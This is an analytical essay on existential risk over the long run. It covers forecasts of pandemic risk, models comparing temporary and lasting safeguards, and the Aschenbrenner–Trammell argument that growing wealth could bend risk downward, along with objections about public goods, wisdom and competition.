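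The tournament provides some evidence about how risk might change within this century, because forecasters answered the same questions for several dates. Clancy uses the answers on pandemics to infer how the annual risk varies. The experts' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. That implies a risk of about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.05% a year between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' figures imply a nearly level risk, of 0.06% and then 0.05% a year.

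The experts' forecasts are weak evidence for a time of perils, although they show a similar pattern on a small scale. Their forecasts for non-engineered pandemics also fall, from about 0.21% a year to 0.07%. Perhaps they expected better vaccines to reduce both dangers. But median forecasts for successive dates can show the same decline if people don't raise their estimates enough for longer periods, or if they think the annual risk is constant but are unsure how high it is, as with Ord's atom of unknown half-life. The forecasts also stop at 2100 and concern pandemics that would leave most people alive.

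A claim that the rate is "fixed" needs a starting date. If the risk had been one in six in every century since those Ethiopian fossils, humanity's chance of surviving until now would have been about 1 in 10¹⁵⁸. If Ord's estimate is right, the risk has therefore risen, by a factor of at least 24 even on the loosest bound in the table. It could still stay constant from now on, perhaps because people cannot uninvent a weapon, but that is a prediction about technology and politics based on only a few decades of experience. The evidence for a constant rate is strongest for natural risk, where a constant rate would have the mildest consequences. At 1 in 8,700 per century, humanity would have even odds of lasting another 600,000 years.

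People who expect the risk to fall should specify how far, because an even chance of lasting as long as the Earth stays habitable requires a risk of at most 1 in 14 million per century. That is more than two million times lower than Ord's estimate for this century and about 1,700 times lower than the strictest bound on natural risk. Natural hazards alone may pose a higher risk than that. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count eighteen mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one per 30 million years. If each would kill everyone, the risk would be 1 in 300,000 per century, nearly fifty times too high. In that case, future people would have to learn to prevent or survive these events.

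By the method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, a record of survival could confirm so low a rate only after about 3.3 billion years without extinction, even at the looser standard of confidence. The case for expecting such a rate has to rest instead on the causes of risk and how, for example, wealth, political wisdom or the settlement of space would change them.

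## How much more is a lasting safeguard worth than a temporary one?

To compare a lasting safeguard with a temporary one, we need a way to value the future each would protect. Most writers on the subject use Ord's model. Tom Adamczewski explained it at greater length, and Thorstad extended it in *High risk, low reward* to challenge the view that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable.

The basic model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that the per-century risk *r* never changes. It also treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, so that nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity gets the value of the *i*-th century only if it survives that century and all the earlier ones, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)ⁱ. Adding up the expected value of every century gives the value of the future:

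*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a catastrophe risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four times the value of one century. At a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999 times that value.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and changes nothing later. The action adds *fr* to the chance of surviving the century. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, because humanity then has this century, worth *v*, and the same future as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The action is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, which is *fv*.

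The risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes the cut larger but shortens the future it protects in the same proportion. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.05 centuries at a risk of 20% and 0.5 at 2%.

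Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century at a constant risk of 20%, and 500 centuries at 0.02%. If value grows with the cube of the time elapsed, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5 centuries at the higher risk and 75 billion centuries at the lower. Growth raises the value of the cut at both levels of risk, but by far more at the lower one. Thorstad is wary of assuming cubic growth, partly because demographers expect the population to shrink.

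### What permanence adds

Under a constant risk, a safeguard that removed all danger for *N* centuries and then vanished would be worth exactly *N* centuries. For a safeguard that cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, Thorstad derives a value of

(*f*/(1 − *f*)) × (*v*/*r*)

At a starting risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, because it lowers the risk only to 18%. A permanent 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% and is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad considers these gains modest, given how optimistic it is to suppose that anyone could reduce the risk in every century at once.

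The same cut is worth much less if it lasts only one century. Dividing the formula by *fv*, the value of a one-century cut, gives 1/((1 − *f*)*r*), so making a safeguard permanent multiplies its value by one over the risk that remains. The 10% cut is worth 5.6 times as much if it lasts forever, and the 90% cut 50 times as much. A safeguard that cuts risk more also gains more from being permanent, because humanity is more likely to survive to benefit from it in later centuries.

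A safeguard that cuts the risk from 20% to a residual risk of 0.1% shows how the gain grows with duration:

| How long the safeguard lasts | Gain over having no safeguard |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 1 century |
| 10 centuries | 9.9 centuries |
| 100 centuries | 95 centuries |
| 1,000 centuries | 629 centuries |
| For ever | 995 centuries |

Over the first 10,000 years, the gain from a safeguard grows almost in proportion to how long it lasts. It then levels off because humanity becomes less and less likely to survive long enough to need the protection. A safeguard that lasts 100,000 years provides 63% of the gain from a permanent one.

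The starting risk barely affects these figures. If the risk without a safeguard were 2% instead of 20%, the permanent safeguard would be worth 950 centuries instead of 995. Thorstad's formula gives a low value when the starting risk is high because it assumes that a safeguard cuts the risk by a fixed proportion, which leaves a high risk high. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a safeguard can bring the risk down to a low level wherever it started. A ban on building a certain weapon might do so if everyone obeyed it, but a slightly better early-warning system would probably remove only part of the risk.

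### If the danger passes by itself

Thorstad thinks that the best way to combine a high present risk with a high value for reducing it is the time of perils hypothesis. In his model, the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a post-peril risk *p*. A future at that lower risk is worth *v*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which we can call *W*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *W*

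The first term is the gain during the peril itself, and it can never exceed *fv*. The second term is usually the important one. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century, *fr*, by the chance of surviving the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, and then by the value of the safe future. With a risk of 20% during the peril, Thorstad finds that a 10% cut in this century's risk has these values, in centuries:

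| Post-peril risk | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 16.)

Thorstad illustrates the effect of a long period of danger with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a coming weekend, but will probably have a long and happy life if they survive it. They have good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the danger instead lasts a year, their chance of surviving is about 1 in 10³⁵, and they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

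He concludes that a high risk is a reason to doubt that reducing it is enormously valuable, unless the period of high risk is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall inconclusive, including growing wealth, growing wisdom and the settlement of space.

His formula also shows when pessimism about the present strengthens the case for acting. The factor *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*. If the peril lasts two centuries and safety follows, the value of a proportional cut rises until the risk reaches 50%, and the cut is worth about eight times as much at 20% as at 2%. If the peril lasts fifty centuries, the value falls once the risk exceeds 2%.

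A temporary safeguard can do as much good as a permanent one if the period of high risk is short. Suppose that the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, which makes the future worth about 641 centuries. A safeguard that held the risk at 0.1% for those two centuries would raise this to 999, and making it permanent would add nothing. If the risk would otherwise stay at 20% forever, the same two-century safeguard would add only about two centuries. The case for permanence is therefore strongest when the danger will not pass by itself.

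### Safeguards that last decades or centuries

Thorstad mostly compares cuts in risk that last one century with cuts that last forever. Muñoz Morán (2023) examines durations in between in *How bad would human extinction be?*, written for the think tank Rethink Priorities. A technical report, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, sets out the mathematics. The model uses one-year steps, and an action's effect can last any number of years. Muñoz Morán calls this duration persistence.

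In one worked example, the universe lasts 10,000 years. The yearly risk is about 0.22% for the first century, which compounds to 20%, and 0.01% after that. The future is then worth about 5,117 years of a world like today's. Halving the risk for five years adds 28.6 years. By the same arithmetic, halving it for the whole first century adds about 600 years, and halving it for all 10,000 years adds about 1,960, roughly three times as much for protection that lasts a hundred times as long.

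Muñoz Morán then combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth in value, making twenty scenarios. One pattern of risk has two "great filters", periods of unusually high danger with a quieter period between them. Another has a risk that decays over time. The figures below are for a cut of one ten-thousandth of the existing risk, with no growth in value, converted into days of a world like today's:

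| Pattern of risk | Cut lasts 1 year | 50 years | 500 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.04 | 1.7 | 11 | 16 |
| Time of perils | 0.65 | 32 | 76 | 114 |
| Two great filters | 0.53 | 26 | 62 | 139 |
| Decaying | 0.04 | 1.8 | 12 | 18 |

Under every pattern, 50 years of protection is worth nearly 50 times as much as one year, but 2,000 years is worth far less than 2,000 times as much. Muñoz Morán attributes the shortfall to the chance that humanity will no longer exist to benefit from the later years.

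A cut in risk that lasts 500 years is worth less with two filters than with a single time of perils, but one that lasts 2,000 years is worth more, probably because it still lowers risk when the second danger arrives. This is some reason to favor lasting safeguards even for someone confident that the present danger will pass.

Growth in value greatly affects what any safeguard is worth, but it doesn't always have much effect on the ratio between the value of a lasting safeguard and that of a temporary one. In the time of perils scenario, cubic growth multiplies the value of a one-year cut in risk by about six million. It multiplies the value of a 2,000-year cut by almost the same factor, so the longer cut is worth 185 times as much as the one-year cut, compared with 176 times without growth. Under constant risk, however, growth raises this ratio from about 440 to about 1,460.

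Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of actions to reduce risk last more than fifty years, because political and technological changes weaken them. Someone else might also have taken the same action a few years later, in which case the original action deserves credit only for the years in between. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* makes the stronger claim that efforts to prevent extinction have almost no effect on the distant future, arguing by analogy with global health programmes, whose measurable effects fade within years or decades. The analogy is weak, because a safeguard that prevents an extinction may affect the distant future through the survivors' descendants, even if the safeguard lapses soon afterwards.

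In all twenty scenarios, Rethink Priorities found that the value of reducing risk stays finite however long the future may be. Muñoz Morán's proof assumes that the risk settles at some level above zero. It does not apply if the risk falls exponentially to zero, so it is not evidence against people who hope for such a fall. In an exchange with critics, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, the model's author agreed that risk is unlikely to stay constant over long eras and that there is not enough data to support the chosen parameters.

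### How confident must we be that risk will fall?

Yetter Chappell replied to Thorstad that we should give some credence to futures in which the risk falls, and the same point applies to this model. Thorstad values a 10% cut in risk at 160 centuries if the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, but at only a tenth of a century if it stays at 20% forever. Someone who gives falling risk a 10% chance and constant risk a 90% chance should value the cut at about 16 centuries. Even if falling risk has only a 1% chance, the cut is worth 1.7 centuries, seventeen times its value under constant risk.

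In a report on the version of the hypothesis in which AI ends the peril, Rethink Priorities quotes a scholar who thinks the risk will quite probably approach zero within a few centuries. On this view, even a 50% chance of reaching such a state makes civilisation's life expectancy "almost as long on a log scale as with 100%", because half of an immense number is still immense.

In the report itself, David Bernard is more doubtful. He breaks the case into 18 premises about the present level of risk, the power of AI to reduce it, the value of the future and the right moral theory. Some require protection that never fails. For example, AI systems that share human aims would have to keep those aims indefinitely, and no bad actor could ever gain control of AI that obeys its developers. If every premise were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all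 were true would be about 1 in 260,000. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%.

Bernard offers these numbers only as an illustration, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For instance, if AI can solve the other dangers, it can probably also stop hostile AI. He thinks a low credence in this version of the hypothesis is reasonable, and says that anyone relying on it alone would have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%.

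Even at a low credence, the cut can be very valuable if the later risk is low enough. With a credence of 0.56%, the 10% cut is worth about one century if the later risk is 0.01%, but about 9,000 centuries if it is one in 100 million. Whether people should act on a small chance of such a large gain is a question in decision theory, and Rethink Priorities warns that an extreme willingness to do so may be fanatical.

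### When people repair a lapsed safeguard

These models assume that a safeguard lasts for a fixed time or forever. Real safeguards can fail at unpredictable times, and people can sometimes restore them. The following example is original to this report, and its numbers are only illustrative. It uses the assumptions of Ord's basic model, with a risk *r* of 20% per century without a safeguard and a residual risk *q* of 0.1% while one works. After each century that humanity survives, there is a chance *d*, the lapse rate, that the safeguard has stopped working.

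Let *A* be the value of the future, in centuries, when the safeguard is working, and *B* its value when the safeguard has lapsed. Then

*A* = (1 − *q*)(1 + (1 − *d*)*A* + *dB*)

If nobody ever restores the safeguard, *B* is 4, the value of a future at a constant risk of 20%. If people always restore it after one century, they first have to survive that century without protection, so *B* = (1 − *r*)(1 + *A*). Solving for *A* gives:

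| Lapse rate per century | Value if nobody restores it | Value if people always restore it after one century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 502 | 833 |
| 1% | 95 | 336 |
| 10% | 14 | 51 |

A safeguard with a 1% chance of lapsing each century lasts ten thousand years on average. Yet if nobody restores it, almost every lapse leads to catastrophe within a few centuries, and the future is worth less than a tenth of what it would be under a safeguard that never lapsed. With repair, humanity survives four lapses in five, and the future is worth about a third of that value. For small lapse rates, the value with repair is close to 1/(*q* + *dr*), so reducing the danger of each lapse helps as much as reducing the lapse rate by the same proportion.

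Faster repair helps even more. If people restored the safeguard within ten years instead of a hundred, the risk during a lapse would be about 2.2%, and the future at a 1% lapse rate would be worth about 820 centuries. If the safeguard lapsed ten times as often but people still restored it within ten years, the future would be worth about 315 centuries, nearly as much as with a 1% lapse rate and century-long gaps. Fast repair can therefore make up for much of a safeguard's lack of permanence. This favours making the safeguard's function last over relying on a fixed rule that is hard to replace once it fails.

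But the advantage of repair depends on surviving the lapse. If an unprotected century carried a 90% risk, the safeguard with a 1% lapse rate would be worth only about 100 centuries with repair, compared with about 91 without it. Repair also doesn't help if someone seizes the safeguard and uses it for other purposes, a possibility the example leaves out.

Repairing a safeguard each time it lapses falls far short of permanence if the aim is to survive for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Suppose the residual risk is one in 100 million per century and each century-long lapse carries a 20% risk. A safeguard that never lapsed would make the future worth 100 million centuries, whereas one with a 1% lapse rate would make it worth about 500. For lapses to add less danger than the residual risk, they would have to occur less than once in 20 million centuries, which is twice the Earth's habitable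 future. Relying on repair for that long would therefore require making each lapse far less dangerous.

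## Will growing wealth bring the risk down?

Risk might fall without anyone designing a permanent safeguard, if people buy more safety as they grow richer. Economists have described a similar pattern in pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to prefer clean air to a little more income. A graph of pollution against income then forms an upside-down U, called an environmental Kuznets curve after Simon Kuznets, who suggested the same shape for inequality. The existential risk Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that the danger of catastrophe also rises and then falls as humanity gets richer. On this view, the time of perils is the period when risk is near its peak.

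### Why richer people would buy more safety

The idea comes from Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the first draft of the 2020 model. The economy in it has two sectors. One makes consumption goods, and the other makes safety goods, a category that runs from non-proliferation treaties to protective equipment in laboratories. Workers produce the goods, scientists improve the technology, and both can move between sectors. The hazard, or yearly rate at which catastrophe threatens, is

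δC^ε H^−β

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total safety output and δ is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by about ε per cent, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β per cent. Aschenbrenner uses totals rather than amounts per person because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many warheads exist and not on how many there are per head.

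Suppose society always puts the same share of its workers and scientists into safety. C and H then grow at the same rate, so growth makes the world steadily safer if β is larger than ε, and more dangerous without limit if ε is larger. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger, since the risk seems to have risen over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety rose from almost nothing. He found no good data on safety spending, so he infers this from broad trends.

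A society in that position can still save itself by moving people into the safety sector as it grows, and Aschenbrenner argues that it would do so out of self-interest. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more, because they can do more with it. *Securing posterity*, his article on the model in Works in Progress, points out that people now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a hundred years ago.

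The strength of this effect depends on γ, where the value of one more unit of consumption is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. Aschenbrenner's simulation uses γ = 1.5, so doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to about 35% of what it was. He starts from average consumption of $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. By his formula, quadrupling consumption to $80,000 raises the value of a year of life tenfold, to $800,000.

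If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person. The total hazard is then finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less and consumption is the stronger force, people still move into safety work, but too slowly, and the hazard settles above zero. The possibilities are as follows:

| | Fixed share spent on safety | Society chooses, γ at most 1 | Society chooses, γ above 1 |
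|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is the stronger force (β > ε) | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| Consumption is somewhat stronger | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
| Consumption is much stronger | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

Most studies of investment and of how much people choose to work put γ above 1. The bottom row is harder to rule out. It applies when (ε − β)/β exceeds a measure of how productive research is, which economists put between 0.5 and 2. If that measure is 0.5, an ε of 0.75 and a β slightly below 0.5 would doom humanity whatever it did. Aschenbrenner calls this case "surprisingly possible". He concentrates on the middle row, which he thinks is more likely and where people's choices make a difference.

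### The rebuilt model

The economist Philip Trammell joined Aschenbrenner to rebuild the theory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop the two sectors. Technology, *A*, grows at a steady rate and sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a fraction *x* of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, either by banning risky kinds of production or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard is

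*k* × *A*ᵃ × *x*ᵇ

with *k*, *a* and *b* constant. Three assumptions matter here. Because *a* is above zero, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds. Because *b* is above 1, each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before. And because *b* is larger than *a*, a society that froze its consumption and put all the gains from new technology into safety could bring the hazard down. Without this last assumption, only a collapse in consumption could prevent catastrophe.

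A planner chooses *x* at every moment to maximise expected welfare, discounting the future at some rate. Early on, people are poor and have less to lose, so the planner sets *x* at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Once people reach a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to cut *x* and the hazard begins to fall.

Survival again requires γ to be above 1. The planner sets the benefit of consuming 1% more equal to the harm from the extra risk, which is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilisation's future. With γ above 1, the benefit shrinks as people get richer while the value of the future approaches a ceiling, so the hazard has to shrink too. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in inverse proportion to elapsed time, which is too slow for survival. The result holds for any discount rate, so even a planner who cares little about distant generations would give them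 a chance of existing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case in which γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at roughly 0.18% some 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. They chose the values partly to produce a clear illustration, so the 65% is not a forecast.

In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak. Growth also has to continue for an extremely long time. If it stopped a thousand years after the peak, when technology would allow almost 500 million times as much consumption as at the peak, the hazard would stay at roughly 0.25% per century, and catastrophe would follow after about 40,000 years on average. Slower growth can also be fatal. If technology grew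 as a power of time instead of exponentially, a chance of lasting survival would require a power above 5 under the simulation's values.

### Is it safe to stand still?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stopping the development of new technology would not remove the danger, because the technology people already have is dangerous too. If the hazard depends on the level of technology, stopping would hold it at today's level, and a constant hazard compounds until catastrophe is almost certain. They imagine returning the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

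Faster growth can reduce total risk, which is the sum, over every level of technology, of the hazard at that level multiplied by the time spent there. Because faster growth shortens the time spent at each level, a temporary acceleration reduces the total if it was finite and does no harm if it was already infinite. The prospect of a richer future also makes survival more valuable now, so the planner takes more care even before the wealth arrives.

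How soon standing still becomes the worse choice is another matter. With the simulation's equations and values, the chances of survival are approximately these:

| Period from today | Technology stops now | Growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 86% |
| 250 years | 76% | 76% |
| 1,000 years | 34% | 66% |
| 10,000 years | 0.002% | 65% |

Stopping growth is the safer course for about two and a half centuries. One commenter in an online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that stagnation might be better than climbing the "risk mountain" if the present risk is low and the peak ahead is very high. Stagnation is certain to be worse only over an unlimited future. Over a finite one, which is better depends on how high the peak is and how long humanity could otherwise last.

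A modest change in speed also has a small effect. A ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year pause would lower it by about the same amount if people learned nothing in the meantime. If they used the pause to cut the hazard in all later years by about 3%, the chance of survival would rise overall.

The argument is weaker for transition risk, the danger of developing a technology, than for state risk, the danger of having it. If each new invention carries its own chance of disaster, stopping development permanently avoids the risk from all later inventions. Speeding up makes the same risks come sooner, but the total stays the same if each invention is equally risky at any pace. If inventions become more dangerous when they arrive close together, faster growth can raise the total risk, though in their model a good policy response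 makes this less likely. They warn that this part of the model assumes one safety measure often covers several experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases does this, but protective equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory.

In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety. According to the revised text, as quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), faster growth reduces state risk but can increase transition risk. The safest rate may therefore be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

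2PM's further claim that speed is the only remedy for danger goes well beyond the result. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Their result also concerns growth in all technologies together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

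### Does consumption or technology drive the risk?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls the 2020 model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it describes the dangers that worry people most. Consumption drives climate change because people burn fuel to produce what they consume, but rogue AI and engineered pandemics come mainly from advances in knowledge. One could not simply replace consumption with technology in Aschenbrenner's formula, because technology is an input to both the consumption and safety sectors, and his proofs may not carry over.

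*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, an online commentary on Aschenbrenner's model, also considers tying risk to technology, but cautions that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage. A civilisation that knew how to build nuclear weapons but never built any would be fairly safe, so it may be reasonable to make risk depend on production after all. This judgement, which the commentary calls speculative, suits nuclear weapons better than pathogens. Building a bomb takes an industry, but researchers assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered for about $100,000, according to Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister.

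In the rebuilt model, technology itself raises the hazard, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad's objection. But they still assume that society can offset the danger by giving up consumption. When a few people can create the danger cheaply, giving up consumption works only if the money goes to something that limits what those people can do, such as screening DNA orders in every country that sells synthetic DNA.

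Thorstad also objects that moving people into the safety sector may not produce safety. More workers cannot stop a large asteroid without new technology, and the means of deflecting one bring the dangers already described. The models can account for a little of this, because safety research that creates some danger is equivalent to less effective safety research, which means a lower β in the first model or a lower *b* in the second. If the exponent is low enough, catastrophe becomes certain. Nobody has measured either exponent, so the objection does not refute the curve, but whether risk would follow it remains an open question.

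### Who would pay?

The most damaging objection accepts the economics of both models but questions their assumption that society allocates its resources optimally. Thorstad sees little reason to expect this, because safety from extinction is a global public good. Every country benefits no matter who pays, so each would rather leave the cost to the others. He thinks the environmental version of the curve may well be enough to prevent the most catastrophic warming, but won't work fast enough to prevent irresponsible damage.

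Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not work through the case of rival countries, but their equations can be applied to it. If the world consists of twenty equal countries and the hazard depends on their average restraint, a country that cuts its own consumption lowers the hazard by only a twentieth as much as if all twenty did so. If each country acts only for its own people, the turning point comes about a century later, and the hazard peaks at around 1.5% a year instead of 0.18%. It then falls at the same slow rate as before, so catastrophe is still not certain, but the chance of survival drops from 65% to roughly 2%.

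Leigh gave a fuller account of these incentives in a May 2026 lecture on the economics of human extinction, which the Australian Treasury published as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He treats the probability of extinction as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that modern economies build dangerous capability faster. A company that makes a more powerful product keeps much of the profit, but the benefits of a safeguard go largely to its rivals and to people not yet born, who cannot vote or pay for their own protection. Governments get little credit for preventing disasters. Insurers can price house fires because they are common, but the record of extinction-level dangers is too thin for governments to work out how much to spend.

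Some of Leigh's evidence supports the wealth effect. He cites the economist Charles Jones, who estimates that spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI could be worthwhile even for people who give no weight to future generations. Jones also notes that countries gave up around 4% of GDP to limit deaths from COVID-19. Rich societies will evidently pay a great deal for safety once a danger is killing people. But Leigh also points out that many rich countries entered 2020 without enough protective equipment or testing capacity, despite warnings from SARS, MERS and Ebola. Waiting to spend until the danger is visible can work against a disease that kills one person in a hundred, but not against one that kills everyone.

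Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede most of this. They cite work arguing that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal even for an impatient society, and they accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. But they think slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is both severe and lasting. Leigh's account suggests it may well be lasting, because countries remain rivals as they get richer. He therefore wants governments to invest in "survival capital", which includes monitoring systems, scientific safeguards and international arrangements, and to assess how any new technology affects the hazard rate.

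### Spending or permanent institutions?

Neither model includes lasting institutions. The planner makes a new choice at every moment and does not bind anyone later. On this reading, the curve seems to make permanent safeguards unnecessary, because each generation will protect itself for its own reasons.

But safety spending can never stop, and it grows until it takes up nearly all potential output. Three hundred years after the peak in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology would allow 400 times as much consumption as at the peak. People would consume less than 3% of that, though they would still be about ten times richer than at the peak. The rest would go to safety, including the output lost by banning dangerous production methods. In a world of rival countries, some authority would have to persuade or compel everyone to accept this.

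Wealth also makes a lapse far more dangerous. With those values, a society that abandoned its precautions today would lose nothing, because in the simulation it has not yet taken any. If it abandoned them three hundred years after the peak, it would face about an even chance of catastrophe within a year. Even consuming 5% of the maximum instead of 2.5% would quadruple the hazard. Repairing lapsed safeguards does a lot of good when an unprotected century carries a 20% risk, but in such a world the repair would come too late.

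Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore a weaker challenge to the need for lasting protection than it first appears. It gives a reason to expect people to want that protection, but it still requires somebody to provide it in every century. It doesn't support a fixed rule, because if a law froze *x* at any level while technology kept growing, the hazard would rise by 2% a year. Precautions have to become stricter as technology advances. A law could instead set a permanent ceiling on the hazard itself, but somebody would still have to keep working out what the ceiling required.

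## Will wisdom, space settlement or the end of invention bring the risk down?

If wealth gives people a reason to want protection but doesn't provide it, something else may have to. People might become wise enough to handle dangerous technology, spread across so many worlds that no single disaster could reach them all, or run out of dangerous things to invent. The risk per century would have to fall from Ord's one in six to about 1 in 14 million for humanity to have an even chance of lasting as long as the Earth stays habitable.

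### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because science had made people powerful faster than they had become wise. If that went on, he wrote, "we will surely destroy ourselves". Ord takes up the idea in *The Precipice*, where he treats humanity as a single young agent that could grow up by acquiring civilisational virtues such as prudence, patience, unity and compassion. A group can have traits that its members lack, so Ord can hope that humanity will become more patient even if individual people do not. A pension fund, for example, plans further ahead than most of the people who pay into it.

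In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither writer explains what growing wiser would involve, why we should expect much of it, or how it would cut the risk quickly. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that an optimist might expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable but regards these trends as moderate, familiar and far too weak to end a time of perils. He then tests two of Ord's virtues.

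Unity would lead governments to weigh the interests of all humanity, not only their own citizens'. Thorstad reasons that a country with 5% of the world's people now counts only a twentieth of the harm from extinction, so unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to it. If the risk fell in proportion, it would drop from one in six per century to 1 in 120, and humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 8,300 years. Only India and China have at least 5% of the world's people, though Thorstad writes that many countries do. The factor is about six for India and for China, 24 for the United States and more than a hundred for the United Kingdom.

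This calculation covers only the incentive to pay for protection. Unity could also reduce the danger itself, since countries build nuclear arsenals mainly because of one another. And where the risk is already falling, as in the wealth models, even a modest reduction from acting together can greatly improve the odds of survival. Thorstad's limit is a strong objection to the claim that unity alone would bring the risk down, but a weaker objection to the claim that unity would help.

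Patience has no comparable limit. A government that now looks fifty years ahead would have twenty million times as much future to protect if it cared equally about all billion years of the Earth's habitable future. Making governments that patient is difficult. Some countries have appointed commissioners for future generations or held citizens' assemblies to represent them, and Thorstad accepts that many such changes have increased attention to climate change. But he doubts that largely impatient people could build institutions that require great sacrifices for the far future, and he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. Voters tolerate some patient institutions, such as independent central banks, but the sacrifices these require bring benefits within a few years.

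Ord's best answer is that wisdom can grow gradually. He argues that some work, such as building institutions to manage new dangers, lowers the risk in many centuries at once, so constant effort could keep reducing it. If the risk halved every century, it would fall from 1 in 6 to 1 in 14 million in about 2,100 years. This is less demanding than a sudden leap in virtue, but it still requires about 21 halvings, and nobody has shown why the risk would keep halving after the first century.

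### Does competition punish caution?

A more sweeping objection, which appeared online in 2026, is that extinction is the default outcome for any civilisation, so caution will lose out even if people become wiser. Suppose everyone learns, on excellent evidence, that a monster asleep in the Pacific will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend a large but affordable sum to stop it. On this view, humanity will almost certainly fail to stop it, because a leader who pays now for a distant benefit loses ground to one who spends the money on industry, arms or popular programmes. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the careless competitors become more intelligent too.

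For the same reason, people cannot rely on learning from experience. Animals evolved immune systems because infections are frequent and usually survivable, so those with better defences outlived the others. This process cannot prepare people for a danger that is rare and kills everyone, because nobody would survive to pass on better defences.

The objection also has a mathematical version. Suppose that in each period a civilisation's strength either rises by 50% or falls by 40%, with equal probability. The average change is a gain of 5%, but one rise and one fall together multiply its strength by 0.9, so a typical civilisation's strength shrinks towards zero. If the changes are small and normally distributed, the long-run growth rate is μ − σ²/2, where μ is the average growth rate and σ measures the size of the swings. The objection's originator admits that this would doom every organism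 and species too if nothing corrected the swings, and that the theory could easily be wrong.

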